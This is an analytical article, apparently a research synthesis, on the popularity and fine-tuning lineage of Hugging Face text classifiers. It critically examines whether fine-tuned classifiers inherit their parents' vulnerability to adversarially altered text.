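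Popular models had longer model cards, more code examples, and more links to research papers and to the code-sharing site GitHub. Wu and colleagues also trained a program to tell the two groups apart from 31 features of each model's page and files. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time. It was less accurate for kinds of models or publishers that weren't in its training data.

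A good model card may attract users, because a developer can see what a classifier does and copy a working example. Popularity may also lead to better cards, since a publisher has more reason to improve the card of a model that thousands of people already use. Well-known organisations may also write better cards, and their reputation may attract users. The study can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that a longer card would make an obscure classifier popular.

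The study also has two limits that matter for text classifiers. Its size rule, set at 300 mebibytes (about 315 megabytes), would remove many ordinary DistilBERT classifiers, because one copy of their weights takes up about 268 megabytes, unless their folders held extra copies. The popular group also contains about 6,700 models, so the study is better evidence of how a model gets into the top tenth than of why 46 classifiers had 95% of downloads.

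theCUBE Research has a better explanation for the most downloaded models. It argues that downloads concentrate on small, older, stable models because companies have already built them into production systems. A model left in place keeps adding downloads as servers restart, so the leaders look more dominant than they would in a count of users. This explanation is an interpretation of the download figures, not something the Hub records.

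The difference between downloads and likes fits this explanation. Likes tend to go to new models that people find exciting. According to theCUBE Research, only one model was in the top 25 by both downloads and likes in 2026. Among the models that Wu and colleagues studied, downloads and likes had a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Engagement with open models usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to research cited by Hugging Face. Even some well-known new models have modest download counts compared with the old classifiers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads in total by late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's autumn report. In the 2024 census, the top 20 text classifiers averaged 3.6 million downloads each in a single month.

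The bottom of the ranking includes experiments and coursework that nobody else needs, because publishing a model costs almost nothing. Coding agents are now adding to the supply. 凤凰网 reported that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub in September 2026, counting datasets and apps as well as models. If many of the new models go unused, the Gini coefficient will rise and the top 1.5% will account for an even larger share of downloads, even if people keep using the same classifiers.

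## How many models are fine-tuned from others, and from which parents?

In January 2024, about 65% of the Hub's text classifiers had an identifiable parent. Most of those parents were probably base encoders such as BERT. Only about 3% of the classifiers seem to have been fine-tuned from another text classifier, and their developers didn't always choose the most downloaded one.

These figures depend on identifying each model's parent. Publishers often don't name it, so researchers infer it from tags, model cards and weights. Each source misses some parents.

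### Base-model tags

The easiest way to identify a model's parent is to read its base-model tag. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of the roughly 1.5 million models then on the Hub had a listed parent. Some of the others have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch.

A tag can also point to a model that no longer exists, as was true for 1,612 of the 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified. One of them, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, accounted for 3,038 broken references, and the researchers had to add it back to its family tree by hand. Other tags may be wrong, because publishers fill them in themselves.

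### Model cards

Many publishers who leave the tag empty mention the parent somewhere in the model card. Qin and colleagues used this to trace the parents of their 45,688 text classifiers:

1. They read the tag. If it named a parent, they used that.
2. If the tag was empty, they gave ChatGPT the model's name and card, along with instructions and worked examples. They asked it for the parent's name, or "N/A" if it couldn't find one.
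3. They matched the answer against the names of known models.

To check the second step, three researchers read the descriptions of 100 random models without a tag and agreed on the right answers. ChatGPT had given the same answer for 97 of them. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 99%.

The 97% also includes both correctly identified parents and correct "N/A" answers, and Qin and colleagues don't say how many there were of each. Suppose 60 of the 100 cards named no parent and all three mistakes were among the other 40. ChatGPT would then have found the right parent for only 37 of those 40 cards, or 92.5%. The check also can't detect a parent that the card never mentions, since the researchers would have missed it too.

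Model names can also be ambiguous. Qin and colleagues list finbert-esg, published by yiyanghkust, as a derivative of ProsusAI's FinBERT, a classifier for financial text. But yiyanghkust appears to have its own model called FinBERT, which is more likely the parent. If so, the model card gave the correct name, but the matching step linked it to the wrong FinBERT.

It isn't clear how many models have a card. Horwitz and colleagues say in one place that over 60% of models have none, and in another that over 50% do. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67%, but they counted cards as short as 11 characters, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that suggests software wrote them.

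### Comparing weights

Even if a publisher says nothing, the weights contain evidence of where a model came from. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, used this to build a program called MoTHer. For fully fine-tuned models, it measures the distance between models u and v layer by layer and takes the average:

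distance(u, v) = (1/L) × (‖u₁ − v₁‖ + ‖u₂ − v₂‖ + … + ‖u_L − v_L‖)

L is the number of layers, and each term is the straight-line distance between the two models' weights in one layer. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent-child steps between two models.

The distance from u to v is the same as from v to u, so it can't show which model is the parent. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie far from the average weight μ:

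kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

Kurtosis tended to rise during pre-training and fall during fine-tuning, so if two models are one fine-tuning step apart, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. MoTHer searches for the family tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link whose direction is the opposite of the one kurtosis suggests.

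MoTHer got 94% of the parent-child links right, including their direction, among 105 fully fine-tuned image models. It got 79% right in a single family of 121 models with five generations. But it assumes that every model has only one parent, and that the user already knows whether a model is at the pre-training or the fine-tuning stage.

Real families on the Hub are much messier. For the atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on three of them, along with a new method that has special rules for common problems:

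| Family | MoTHer | New method | New method without its rule for compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (language model) | 33% | 79% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (language model) | 19% | 80% | 37% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (image generator) | 51% | 85% | 85% |

These are the main problems:

- **Duplicates.** People download a popular model and upload it again unchanged. The copy is exactly as far from every other model as the original is, so the distances can't show which of the two is a third model's parent. The new method assumes that copies have no derivatives.
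- **Compressed copies.** A quantized model's weights are nearly the same as its parent's, which causes almost the same confusion. The new method assumes that these have no derivatives either.
- **Repeated fine-tuning.** A developer may fine-tune one parent several times with slightly different settings. Suppose a model has only two weights, the parent is at (0, 0), and two fine-tunes end up at (3, 4) and (3, 5). The second fine-tune is 5.8 from its parent but only 1 from its sibling, so a program that picks the closest model will get the parent wrong.
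- **Merges.** The new method takes the names of a merged model's parents from its model card, because popular merging software usually lists them there.

The new method uses upload dates to tell parents from children. In 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented pairs, the parent was on the Hub first. Dates are less useful for old text classifiers. BERT and any early BERT classifier have the same creation date because, according to Laufer and colleagues, the Hub lists March 2, 2022 for every model uploaded before it began recording creation dates.

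Weight comparison would also miss some of the most important links between text models. DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT, so the two models' layers don't correspond one to one. MoTHer treats models with different architectures as unrelated, which would put DistilBERT and the SST-2 sentiment classifier in a different family from BERT.

None of the three test families consists of text classifiers, so the new method could do better or worse on classifiers. The tests also used links that publishers had documented, and undocumented models may be harder to place. Comparing all 45,688 classifiers with each other would take a lot of computation, because they make about a billion pairs. Horwitz and colleagues reduced the computation by comparing only 100 neurons from each model, with almost no loss of accuracy.

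These methods work only on models that researchers can access. A company can fine-tune a classifier on its own data and never publish the result, and Horwitz and colleagues think private collections hold many more models than public ones. Any count of derivatives on the Hub is therefore likely to be well below the total number, public and private.

### Where text classifiers come from

Qin and colleagues found a parent for 64.66% of their text classifiers, or about 29,540. They linked these models into about 29,150 fine-tuning chains (they give the total as 29,148 in one place and 29,153 in another). The chains are short, with an average of 2.04 models:

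- 96.48% have two models
- 3.40% have three, which is about 990 chains
- 0.12% have some other length, which is about 35 chains

Only 455 of the classifiers, or 1%, served as parents.

Qin and colleagues don't say how many of the two-model chains start with a base encoder and how many start with a finished classifier, which can pass on wrong labels too. Their table of the most reused classifiers makes it possible to estimate the answer. It shows that the SST-2 classifier has 137 derivatives, and that these make up 10.75% of all the parent-derivative pairs. The total number of pairs should therefore be:

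137 / 0.1075 ≈ 1,274

The table has nine other classifiers, and 1,274 is the only whole number that fits all ten percentages after rounding.

That is far fewer than the 29,540 classifiers with a parent, most likely because the table counts a pair only if the parent is also one of the 45,688 text classifiers. If so, the other 28,270 or so, about 96% of those with a parent, have parents outside the census, presumably mostly base encoders such as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

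This is an inference, but other numbers in the paper support it. The chains contain 31,672 different models, and every model in a chain either has a parent or is one. The 29,540 classifiers with a parent and the 455 that served as parents total at most 30,000. At least 1,670 models must therefore be parents from outside the census, although a few could be the same model under two names.

The chain lengths are also consistent with the 1,274 pairs in which one classifier was fine-tuned from another. Such a pair is part of a chain of at least three models if the parent classifier was itself fine-tuned from a base encoder, and there are roughly 1,000 chains of three or more. The number of chains can be a little lower than the number of pairs because some parent classifiers have no known parent, so their chains have only two models.

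Qin and colleagues write that they matched parents' names against the other models they had collected, which would leave out most base encoders. If so, the chains couldn't contain 31,672 models. Their list of models and parents is public, so anyone can check.

If the inference is right, a flaw in a widely used base encoder could have spread to many more text classifiers than a flaw in any finished classifier. Chains of three models, like the one through the SST-2 classifier, are rare.

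### The most reused classifiers

The ten classifiers with the most derivatives had 394 between them, or 31% of the 1,274 pairs:

| Rank as parent | Classifier | Derivatives | Share of pairs | Rank by downloads | Monthly downloads per derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english | 137 | 10.75% | 5 | 50,000 |
| 2 | twitter-roberta-base-sentiment-latest | 45 | 3.53% | 1 | 192,000 |
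| 3 | twitter-roberta-base-sentiment | 38 | 2.98% | 12 | 46,000 |
| 4 | bert-base-multilingual-uncased-sentiment | 33 | 2.59% | 13 | 47,000 |
| 5 | minilm-l12-h384-uncased | 32 | 2.51% | 133 | 390 |
| 6 | finbert | 26 | 2.04% | 14 | 53,000 |
| 7 | roberta-large-mnli | 23 | 1.81% | 46 | 4,100 |
| 8 | twitter-xlm-roberta-base-sentiment | 21 | 1.65% | 16 | 52,000 |
| 9 | xlm-roberta-base-language-detection | 20 | 1.57% | 27 | 25,000 |
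| 10 | sentiment-roberta-large-english | 19 | 1.49% | 44 | 6,200 |

A model can rank very differently by downloads and by number of derivatives. MiniLM was fifth by number of derivatives but 133rd by downloads. The second, third and fourth most downloaded classifiers and the popular financial-news classifier aren't in the table, so each had at most 19 derivatives.

MiniLM, a small general-purpose encoder from Microsoft, seems to be in the census only because its page has the text-classification label. It isn't much use for labelling text until someone fine-tunes it, which would explain why it has so many derivatives relative to its downloads. Its 32 derivatives therefore probably belong with the classifiers made from base encoders, which would leave at most 1,242 pairs in which both models are finished classifiers.

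Apart from MiniLM and roberta-large-mnli, the eight models are in the same order on both lists, except that the top two swap places. Downloads therefore indicate the order of the most reused classifiers fairly well, but anyone who used them to choose which parents to test for flaws would miss MiniLM.

Reuse is also less concentrated than downloads. The top five parents had 22% of the pairs, while the top five classifiers by downloads had 43% to 49% of downloads. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for parents is about 0.02, roughly a third of the figure for downloads. This may be because developers look for a parent close to their own subject. FinBERT's listed derivatives include finbert-fomc and cryptobert, which, judging by their names, deal with US central bank statements and with cryptocurrency.

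The SST-2 classifier also shows how much a count can depend on the method. The Hub now lists 141 fine-tunes of it, only four more than Qin and colleagues found in January 2024. People have probably published more than four in the almost three years since. The Hub's list relies on tags, while Qin and colleagues also read the model cards, so the list is probably missing many fine-tunes whose publishers left the tag empty.

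### Family trees across the whole Hub

Laufer and colleagues used tags to build family trees for the whole Hub, which then had 1.86 million models. The tree for Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, is a typical small one, with 147 models over five generations. IBM's original has five fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions as direct derivatives. Only two of these 18, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own.

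Across the Hub, they found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. That is about 10% of all models, but it leaves out fine-tunes without a tag. About 41,000 of the fine-tunes (21%) have a known grandparent, meaning that their parent was itself fine-tuned from another model, and about 11,000 (6%) have a known great-grandparent. A few family trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

By comparison, only about 3.5% of the text classifier chains have three or more models. The two studies used different methods and took place more than a year apart, but the gap is large enough to suggest that text classifiers have shorter chains than models on the Hub in general, possibly because most developers start from a base encoder and need only one round of fine-tuning.

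Laufer and colleagues found that publishers list different tasks for the parent and the derivative in 23% of links. The changes are mostly from early-stage tasks, such as filling in hidden words (BERT's task), to later ones, such as classification.

Longer ancestries are found mostly among language models. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96% of image models were one step away from the original model in their family, compared with 55% of text models. More than 5% of text models were at least five steps away. Horwitz and colleagues counted a compressed copy of a fine-tune as another step, so text families look deeper in these figures than they would if only fine-tuning were counted.

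*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models (1.26%) were the parents of 80% of the fine-tuned models in its data. Fine-tuning was less concentrated in the text classifier census, where the top six of 455 parents, about the same fraction, accounted for 24% of the pairs.

The 80% figure is a poor guide to text classifiers, however, because Bhandari and colleagues left out BERT and its variants, which are probably the most common parents of these classifiers. The exclusion was reasonable because they wanted to measure how quickly a model attracts fine-tunes after its release, and the Hub's dates for these models are years too late. They also identified fine-tunes from tags and model names, so they will have missed some.

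### How many downloads go to later generations

A model can have many descendants that hardly anyone downloads. Longpre and colleagues therefore measured each type of derived model by its share of downloads. They used 2,875 popular models, and annotators looked up each model's parents by hand. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pre-training for 16%, and quantized models for 4%.

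They also report that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation, but this doesn't match their other figures. For the second round alone, they list 7% for further pre-training, 5% for fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights, and 4% for ordinary fine-tuning, which add up to 16%. Some models may be in more than one category, or the 7% may refer only to models with more than two rounds. The safest reading is that between 7% and 16% of downloads in this group went to models at least two steps from the original.

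The group suggests that most people who download a popular model get either an original or a direct derivative of one. Because it contains only popular models, it can't show how many obscure models are several steps from the original.

### Separating fine-tunes from compressed copies

Many totals for "derivatives" combine fine-tuned models with compressed copies. A compressed copy has not been retrained for a different task, so it should give nearly the same answers as its parent, including nearly all the same wrong ones. It's an open question which flaws survive fine-tuning. Compressed copies also rarely have derivatives of their own. Horwitz and colleagues found none for 99.41% of quantized models, probably because developers prefer to build on the more accurate original.

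Counting all derivatives as fine-tunes can greatly exaggerate how much fine-tuning people do. Granite 3.1, for example, has 18 direct derivatives, but only five are fine-tunes. The problem is also growing, since among the popular models Longpre and colleagues studied, the share of downloads going to models that use quantization rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with derivatives, the descendants together had more downloads than the parent. They attribute this partly to popular quantized versions, which are compressed copies, so the finding doesn't mean that fine-tunes are usually more popular than their parents.

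Quantization, which compresses a model, is most useful for language models with billions of weights. Text classifiers probably have fewer quantized copies, because most are already small enough to run on an ordinary computer. A total that counts both quantized copies and fine-tuned models will therefore tend to make large language models look more heavily reused than text classifiers, even if developers fine-tune both equally often.

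### Qwen's share of new derivatives

Since 2024, Alibaba's Qwen models have become the most common starting point for new language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adapters rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share for Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

They left out most compressed copies by excluding GGUF and MLX, two formats that people use to run models on their own computers. They also required each derivative to have more than five downloads. They attribute an odd result for June 2024 mostly to spam that these filters missed.

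Qwen's 69% is a share of new derivatives in one month, so it doesn't show how many Qwen derivatives exist. It also covers only derivatives of the text-generating models that Lambert and Brand track. They chose this group partly because small, specialised models such as classifiers can dominate fine-tuning counts while having little effect on technical progress. A spam filter fine-tuned from BERT and published in February 2026, for example, isn't included in the total.

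## Do fine-tuned classifiers inherit their parents' weakness to altered text?

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a text classifier's weakness to altered text. In the main experiment on Hugging Face models, eight of ten derivatives were easier to fool than their parents, and texts that fooled a parent usually fooled its derivative too. This overlap is limited evidence of inheritance, because unrelated classifiers also fail on many of the same texts, and the experiment didn't include any for comparison.

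### The ten pairs

Qin and colleagues looked for pairs in which one finished classifier was fine-tuned from another. Only about 3% of the Hub's text classifiers seem to have been made this way. They kept a pair if both publishers had declared their training data and both models had at least 30 downloads. Ten pairs met these criteria, but they contain only 18 different models because three derivatives have FinBERT as their listed parent. Adding two other popular classifiers brought the total to 20.

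The test used 100 texts from each of four datasets of English reviews: SST-2, IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes for films, and Amazon for products. The sentences in SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes come from the same collection, so the datasets are less varied than they look. All the texts came from the datasets' training sets, so some classifiers may have been trained on them.

Qin and colleagues attacked each model with six methods. Two change characters, two replace words with near-synonyms, one paraphrases sentences, and one generates new text that stays close to the original. They applied each method to 400 texts, for a total of 2,400 attacks per model.

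The purposes in this table are judged mostly from the models' names:

| Pair | Parent | Derivative | Apparent purpose | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distilroberta-finetuned-tweets-hate-speech | detect-acoso-twitter-es | hate speech in English, then harassment in Spanish | up more than 30 points |
| 2 | reviews-sentiment-analysis | revsen-v1 | sentiment of reviews | up |
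| 3 | finbert | finbert-fomc | financial sentiment, then central bank statements | up |
| 4 | finbert | cryptobert | financial sentiment, then cryptocurrency | up |
| 5 | finbert | finbert-esg | financial sentiment, then company sustainability | up more than 35 points |
| 6 | erlangshen-roberta-330m-sentiment | erlangshen-sentiment-finetune | sentiment in Chinese | up |
| 7 | distilroberta-finetuned-financial-news-sentiment-analysis | fs-distilroberta-fine-tuned | financial text | up |
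| 8 | japanese-sentiment-analysis | bert-japanese_finetuned-sentiment-analysis | sentiment in Japanese | up |
| 9 | suicidal-electra | suicidality | suicide risk | down |
| 10 | electra-small-finetuned-malay-english | electra-small-doa-finetuned-ms-en-v3 | text in Malay and English | down |

### Three measures

The experiment uses three measures:

attack success rate = attacked texts that get a wrong label / all attacked texts

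change after fine-tuning = derivative's attack success rate − parent's attack success rate

transfer rate = texts on which the attack succeeds against both models / texts on which it succeeds against the parent

Suppose an attack on 100 reviews succeeds against the parent on 50 of them and against the derivative on 60, including 40 of the 50 that succeeded against the parent. The attack success rate is 10 percentage points higher for the derivative (60% versus 50%), and the transfer rate is 40/50, or 80%.

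The change after fine-tuning shows whether the derivative is easier to fool overall, but its new training data could make it much easier to fool even if it inherited nothing. The transfer rate is closer to what people mean by an inherited flaw because it shows whether the two models fail on the same texts.

### What the attacks found

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean attack success rate, 20 models | 52.70% |
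| Lowest and highest model | about 30% and 78% |
| Mean change after fine-tuning | +12.60 points |
| Mean change in the eight BERT-type pairs | +16.84 points |
| Mean transfer rate | 78.57% |
| Success rate against derivatives on ordinary texts | 58.24% |

"BERT-type" here includes close relatives such as RoBERTa. The paper's introduction gives 12.60 points as the rise for these models alone, but the results section gives 16.84, so 12.60 is presumably the mean for all ten pairs. If so, attack success fell by an average of about 4.4 points in the two ELECTRA pairs.

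The methods that swap words succeeded most often. One of the character methods and the method that generates new text did worst.

The 52.70% depends heavily on this choice of methods. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, used a more thorough search for word changes and succeeded more than 99% of the time. Their targets included a RoBERTa classifier trained on altered texts to make it harder to fool.

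### What counts as a wrong label?

Only one of the ten pairs seems to have been built for the kind of text in the test. The others include classifiers for Japanese, Chinese and Spanish text, and one for suicide risk. A classifier that sorts company reports by sustainability topic has no correct label for an English film review, so it isn't clear what it means for an attack to make its answer wrong.

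Qin and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of altered texts that get an incorrect prediction. If "incorrect" means different from the dataset's label, the rate includes mistakes that the classifier would have made on the original text. A Japanese sentiment classifier that guesses at random between positive and negative on English reviews would have an attack success rate of about 50% even on unaltered reviews, which is close to the mean of 52.70%.

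By the same definition, every answer from the sustainability classifier should be wrong, since it has no "positive" or "negative" label. Yet no model's rate was above about 78%. The software may therefore have counted an attack as successful whenever the classifier gave the altered text a different label from the original. That measure would make sense in any language, but it would show how easily the classifier changes its answer, not how often it is wrong.

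The problem affects the rise after fine-tuning most. The two largest rises were in pair 1, where the derivative works in a different language from its parent, and pair 5, where it has a different set of labels. Pair 5 may not even be a real pair, given the probable mix-up between the two models called FinBERT. Without these two pairs, the mean change for the other eight would be at most 7.6 points:

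(10 × 12.60 − 30 − 35) / 8 ≈ 7.6

Most derivatives were still easier to fool than their parents, but two comparisons that are hard to interpret account for much of the average rise.

Qin and colleagues conclude that it is safer to use a BERT-type classifier unchanged than to fine-tune it. That advice is of little use to a developer whose task the parent can't do, such as finding harassment in Spanish when the parent is an English hate-speech classifier. That developer needs to know whether a Spanish classifier fine-tuned from a different parent would be harder to fool, which the experiment doesn't test.

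### How much of the transfer rate is inheritance?

A transfer rate of 78.57% is evidence that a derivative inherits its parent's mistakes only if it is higher than the derivative's ordinary attack success rate. If an attack fools the derivative on nearly every text, it will also fool it on nearly every text that fooled the parent, whether or not the two models are related.

Qin and colleagues found that attacks on the derivatives succeeded 78.57% of the time on texts that had fooled the parent, compared with 58.24% on the standard test texts. The relevant figure for inheritance is the 20.33-point gap between these rates.

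It may even understate the link between the models, because the standard texts include the ones that fooled the parent. If 58.24% is the derivatives' mean, subtracting the rise of 12.60 points gives a mean of 45.64% for the parents. The derivatives' success rate on texts that had *not* fooled the parent would then be roughly

(58.24% − 45.64% × 78.57%) / (100% − 45.64%) ≈ 41%

An attack on a fine-tuned classifier was perhaps twice as likely to succeed if the same text had fooled its parent. This is a rough estimate because it treats averages over very different models and methods as if they came from one experiment.

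The paper's introduction gives a transfer rate of 71.3% instead of 78.57%, and Qin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower figure would shrink the gap to 13 points.

Averaging can also produce a gap on its own. Suppose there are two attack methods, one strong and one weak, and that success against the parent has nothing to do with success against the derivative. (The numbers are invented.)

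| Method | Texts attacked | Fools the parent | Fools the derivative | Fools both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Weak | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 110 | 110 | 85 |

The pooled transfer rate is 85/110, or 77%, and the ordinary success rate is 110/200, or 55%. This 22-point gap appears even though no weakness is inherited and no text is easier to attack than another. Calculating the rates separately for each method and then averaging them would avoid this. Qin and colleagues chart a transfer rate for each method, but it isn't clear whether both of the figures they compare were averaged across methods this way.

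### Some texts are easy to attack on any model

Even a gap that remains after these checks could come from the texts. If a classifier barely labels a lukewarm review as positive, a small change can flip the label, and the review is probably borderline for other classifiers too.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether vulnerable texts can be predicted. They attacked classifiers made from three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and trained a small program to recognise the texts that needed only slight changes to fool the classifiers. They then used the program to predict which texts would be vulnerable on an ELECTRA classifier that was not used in training. On film reviews, it scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. A simpler method, picking the texts on which the classifiers were least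 confident, scored 0.24.

So vulnerability is partly a property of the text, although a score of 0.46 leaves a lot unexplained. It also depends on the attack. When Raina and Gales ranked texts by how little change was needed to fool the model, the rankings from two attack methods had a correlation below 0.2 for every model they checked. A fair comparison between a derivative and an unrelated classifier would therefore have to use the same attack method on both.

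Text altered to fool one model can also fool another, even if the two have no common ancestor. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) took alterations designed to fool an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in order, and tested them on a separate BERT classifier. The alterations reduced the BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, provide the best measurements of this effect. They trained 63 classifiers on the same data, attacked each one, and showed 500 of its successful altered texts to every other classifier. These are some of the results for news articles under one of their word-swapping attacks:

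| Altered texts made against | Shown to | Share that fooled the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BERT family | BERT family | 39.6% |
| BERT family | LSTM | 35.7% |
| LSTM | BERT family | 19.0% |
| Classifiers with random initial word vectors | Others of the same kind | 45.7% |

The last row is the most useful for judging inheritance because its classifiers used no pre-trained weights, so they couldn't have inherited anything from one another. Nearly half of the altered texts still carried over. Yuan and colleagues also found altered texts that fooled all 63 classifiers, and they attribute such failures partly to biases in the training data.

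### Did the test replay altered texts or start again?

There are two ways to test whether a parent's weak spots carry over to its derivative:

- **Replay.** The researcher alters a review until the parent gets it wrong, then shows exactly the same altered review to the derivative.
- **Fresh attack.** The researcher notes which original reviews could be turned against the parent, then attacks those originals again, this time adjusting the changes to fool the derivative.

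Replay is a much harder test than a fresh attack, because the altered text was designed for another model. It also matters more for security, because if it works, an attacker can prepare texts on a public parent and use them against a company's private derivative without testing them on it first. A fresh attack requires access to the derivative and usually many attempts.

Qin and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether they ran fresh attacks on the derivative or replayed altered texts that had fooled the parent. Their definition of the transfer rate, which refers to an "original sample" that succeeds against both models, and their comparison with the success rate on a standard dataset both suggest fresh attacks. But they also write that they generated altered texts, used the parent to identify the vulnerable ones and checked whether these fooled the derivative, which suggests replay.

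If the 78.57% came from replaying texts altered to fool the parent, it is about twice the rate that Yuan and colleagues found between separately trained classifiers of the BERT family. The data and attacks were different, but a difference that large would be a good sign of inheritance. If it came from new attacks on the original texts, it is less surprising. Raina and Gales fooled ordinary fine-tuned classifiers on 61% to 85% of film reviews with single methods, and on at least 96% when they counted a success by any of four methods. New attacks seem the more likely explanation, so the 78.57% shouldn't be taken as the chance that a text altered to fool a parent will also fool its derivative.

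### The missing control

The experiment needed a classifier that does the derivative's job but has a different parent. For a derivative of the SST-2 sentiment classifier, for example, the test could work like this:

1. Train a control classifier on the derivative's own data, starting from an encoder that someone pre-trained separately. Check that it is about as accurate as the derivative.
2. Attack the parent and keep the altered texts that fool it.
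3. Show these texts to both the derivative and the control.
4. Subtract the control's failure rate from the derivative's.

If 60% of the altered texts fool the derivative and 45% fool the control, about 15 points can be attributed to inheritance from the parent. The other 45 points would reflect difficult texts, similar training data or weaknesses that all such classifiers have.

The control should tokenize text the same way as the derivative. Yuan and colleagues found that differences in tokenization reduced transfer more than differences in architecture, word vectors or model size. A parent and its fine-tuned derivative almost always use the same vocabulary, so a control with a different one would make inheritance look larger than it is.

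Yuan and colleagues used a similar design. They trained each model twice, with different random starting values, and used the transfer between the two copies as a baseline. Under one attack, transfer from a model with a different architecture was about 15 to 20 points below the baseline. Under another, it was only about 2 points below, so altered text that fooled an unrelated classifier could transfer almost as well as text that fooled a second copy of the same model.

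However, their baseline can't isolate inheritance for BERT, because both copies of a BERT classifier start from the same public encoder. The failures they share could come from the encoder, the training data or both. This matters because most of the Hub's text classifiers seem to descend directly from base encoders. A base encoder has no attack success rate of its own, so researchers can detect what it passes on only by comparing classifiers built on different encoders.

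### Is ELECTRA different?

Attack success rose in all eight BERT-type pairs and fell in both ELECTRA pairs. Qin and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA's pre-training prepares it for word-swapping attacks because that training also involves replaced words.

The pattern is probably not pure coincidence. If architecture made no difference and two of the ten pairs fell, the chance that they would be the two ELECTRA pairs is 1 in 45. But two pairs aren't enough to establish an ELECTRA effect. The ten pairs also differ in language, task, size and publisher, and with so many differences, one will often happen to separate the falls from the rises. It is also unclear what the falls mean, because neither ELECTRA pair seems to have been built for English reviews.

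Other evidence suggests that any advantage is small. Raina and Gales fine-tuned BERT and ELECTRA on the same film reviews and attacked both:

| Attack | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Word swaps, method A | 80.7% | 76.1% |
| Word swaps, method B | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Word swaps, method C | 78.2% | 73.3% |
| Word swaps, method D | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Success by any of the four | 96.1% | 97.3% |

ELECTRA was 3 to 7 points harder to fool with each method, but someone who could try all four methods would have fooled either model almost every time. These models were fine-tuned only once, so the results don't show whether a second round of fine-tuning makes ELECTRA more robust.

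DeBERTa-v3, a newer encoder, also uses ELECTRA-style pre-training, in which the model learns to spot replaced words. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples to classify the relation between two words. It was 89.8% accurate on clean text, but only 60.7% accurate after a character was deleted and 56.8% after two were swapped. The pre-training didn't make this model robust to typos, though word pairs are an extreme case because a single typo can spoil half of the input.

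### Does an extra round of fine-tuning make a classifier weaker?

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of reuse. The researchers used two methods to train classifiers for hate speech, political bias and gender bias. In the first, they fine-tuned a general language model directly on 600 examples of the target task. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on 12,000 examples of one of the other tasks before training it on the target task, so the final classifier had a finished classifier as its parent.

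This design avoids the main problems with the ten Hub pairs. Both versions have the same labels, language and test texts, and the attack success rate counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. These are the averages for the encoders, over three tasks and two word-swapping attacks:

| Encoder | Attack success, direct | Attack success, via another classifier | Change |
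|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47% | 53% | +6 points |
| BERT-large | 49% | 51% | +2 points |
| RoBERTa | 41% | 49% | +8 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 41% | 45% | +4 points |

Attack success rose in 25 of 30 combinations of model and task across all ten models, which include text generators such as GPT-2. The mean rise was about 3 points, compared with 12.60 points for the Hub pairs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Turbal and colleagues compare two versions of the same classifier and Qin and colleagues compare a derivative with its parent. But the smaller figure is a better estimate of the added risk of starting from a finished classifier instead of a base encoder.

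The paper reports its changes as percentages of the starting value, which makes them look larger. Its most prominent example is a 20.4% increase for GPT-2, from 39.7% to 47.8%, which is a rise of 8.1 points. (The text says this was for hate speech, but the table of results shows that it was for gender bias.)

Attack success rose less on average for the larger encoders than for the smaller ones, but the results varied a lot by task. For RoBERTa-large, attack success fell by 4 points for gender bias and rose by 12 for political bias.

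Turbal and colleagues didn't check whether the two-stage classifiers failed on the same texts as their parents, so the rise isn't necessarily inherited. The two-stage classifiers also had far more training, which could weaken a classifier whatever the extra data was about. A fuller test would add a third version trained on 12,000 extra examples of the target task.

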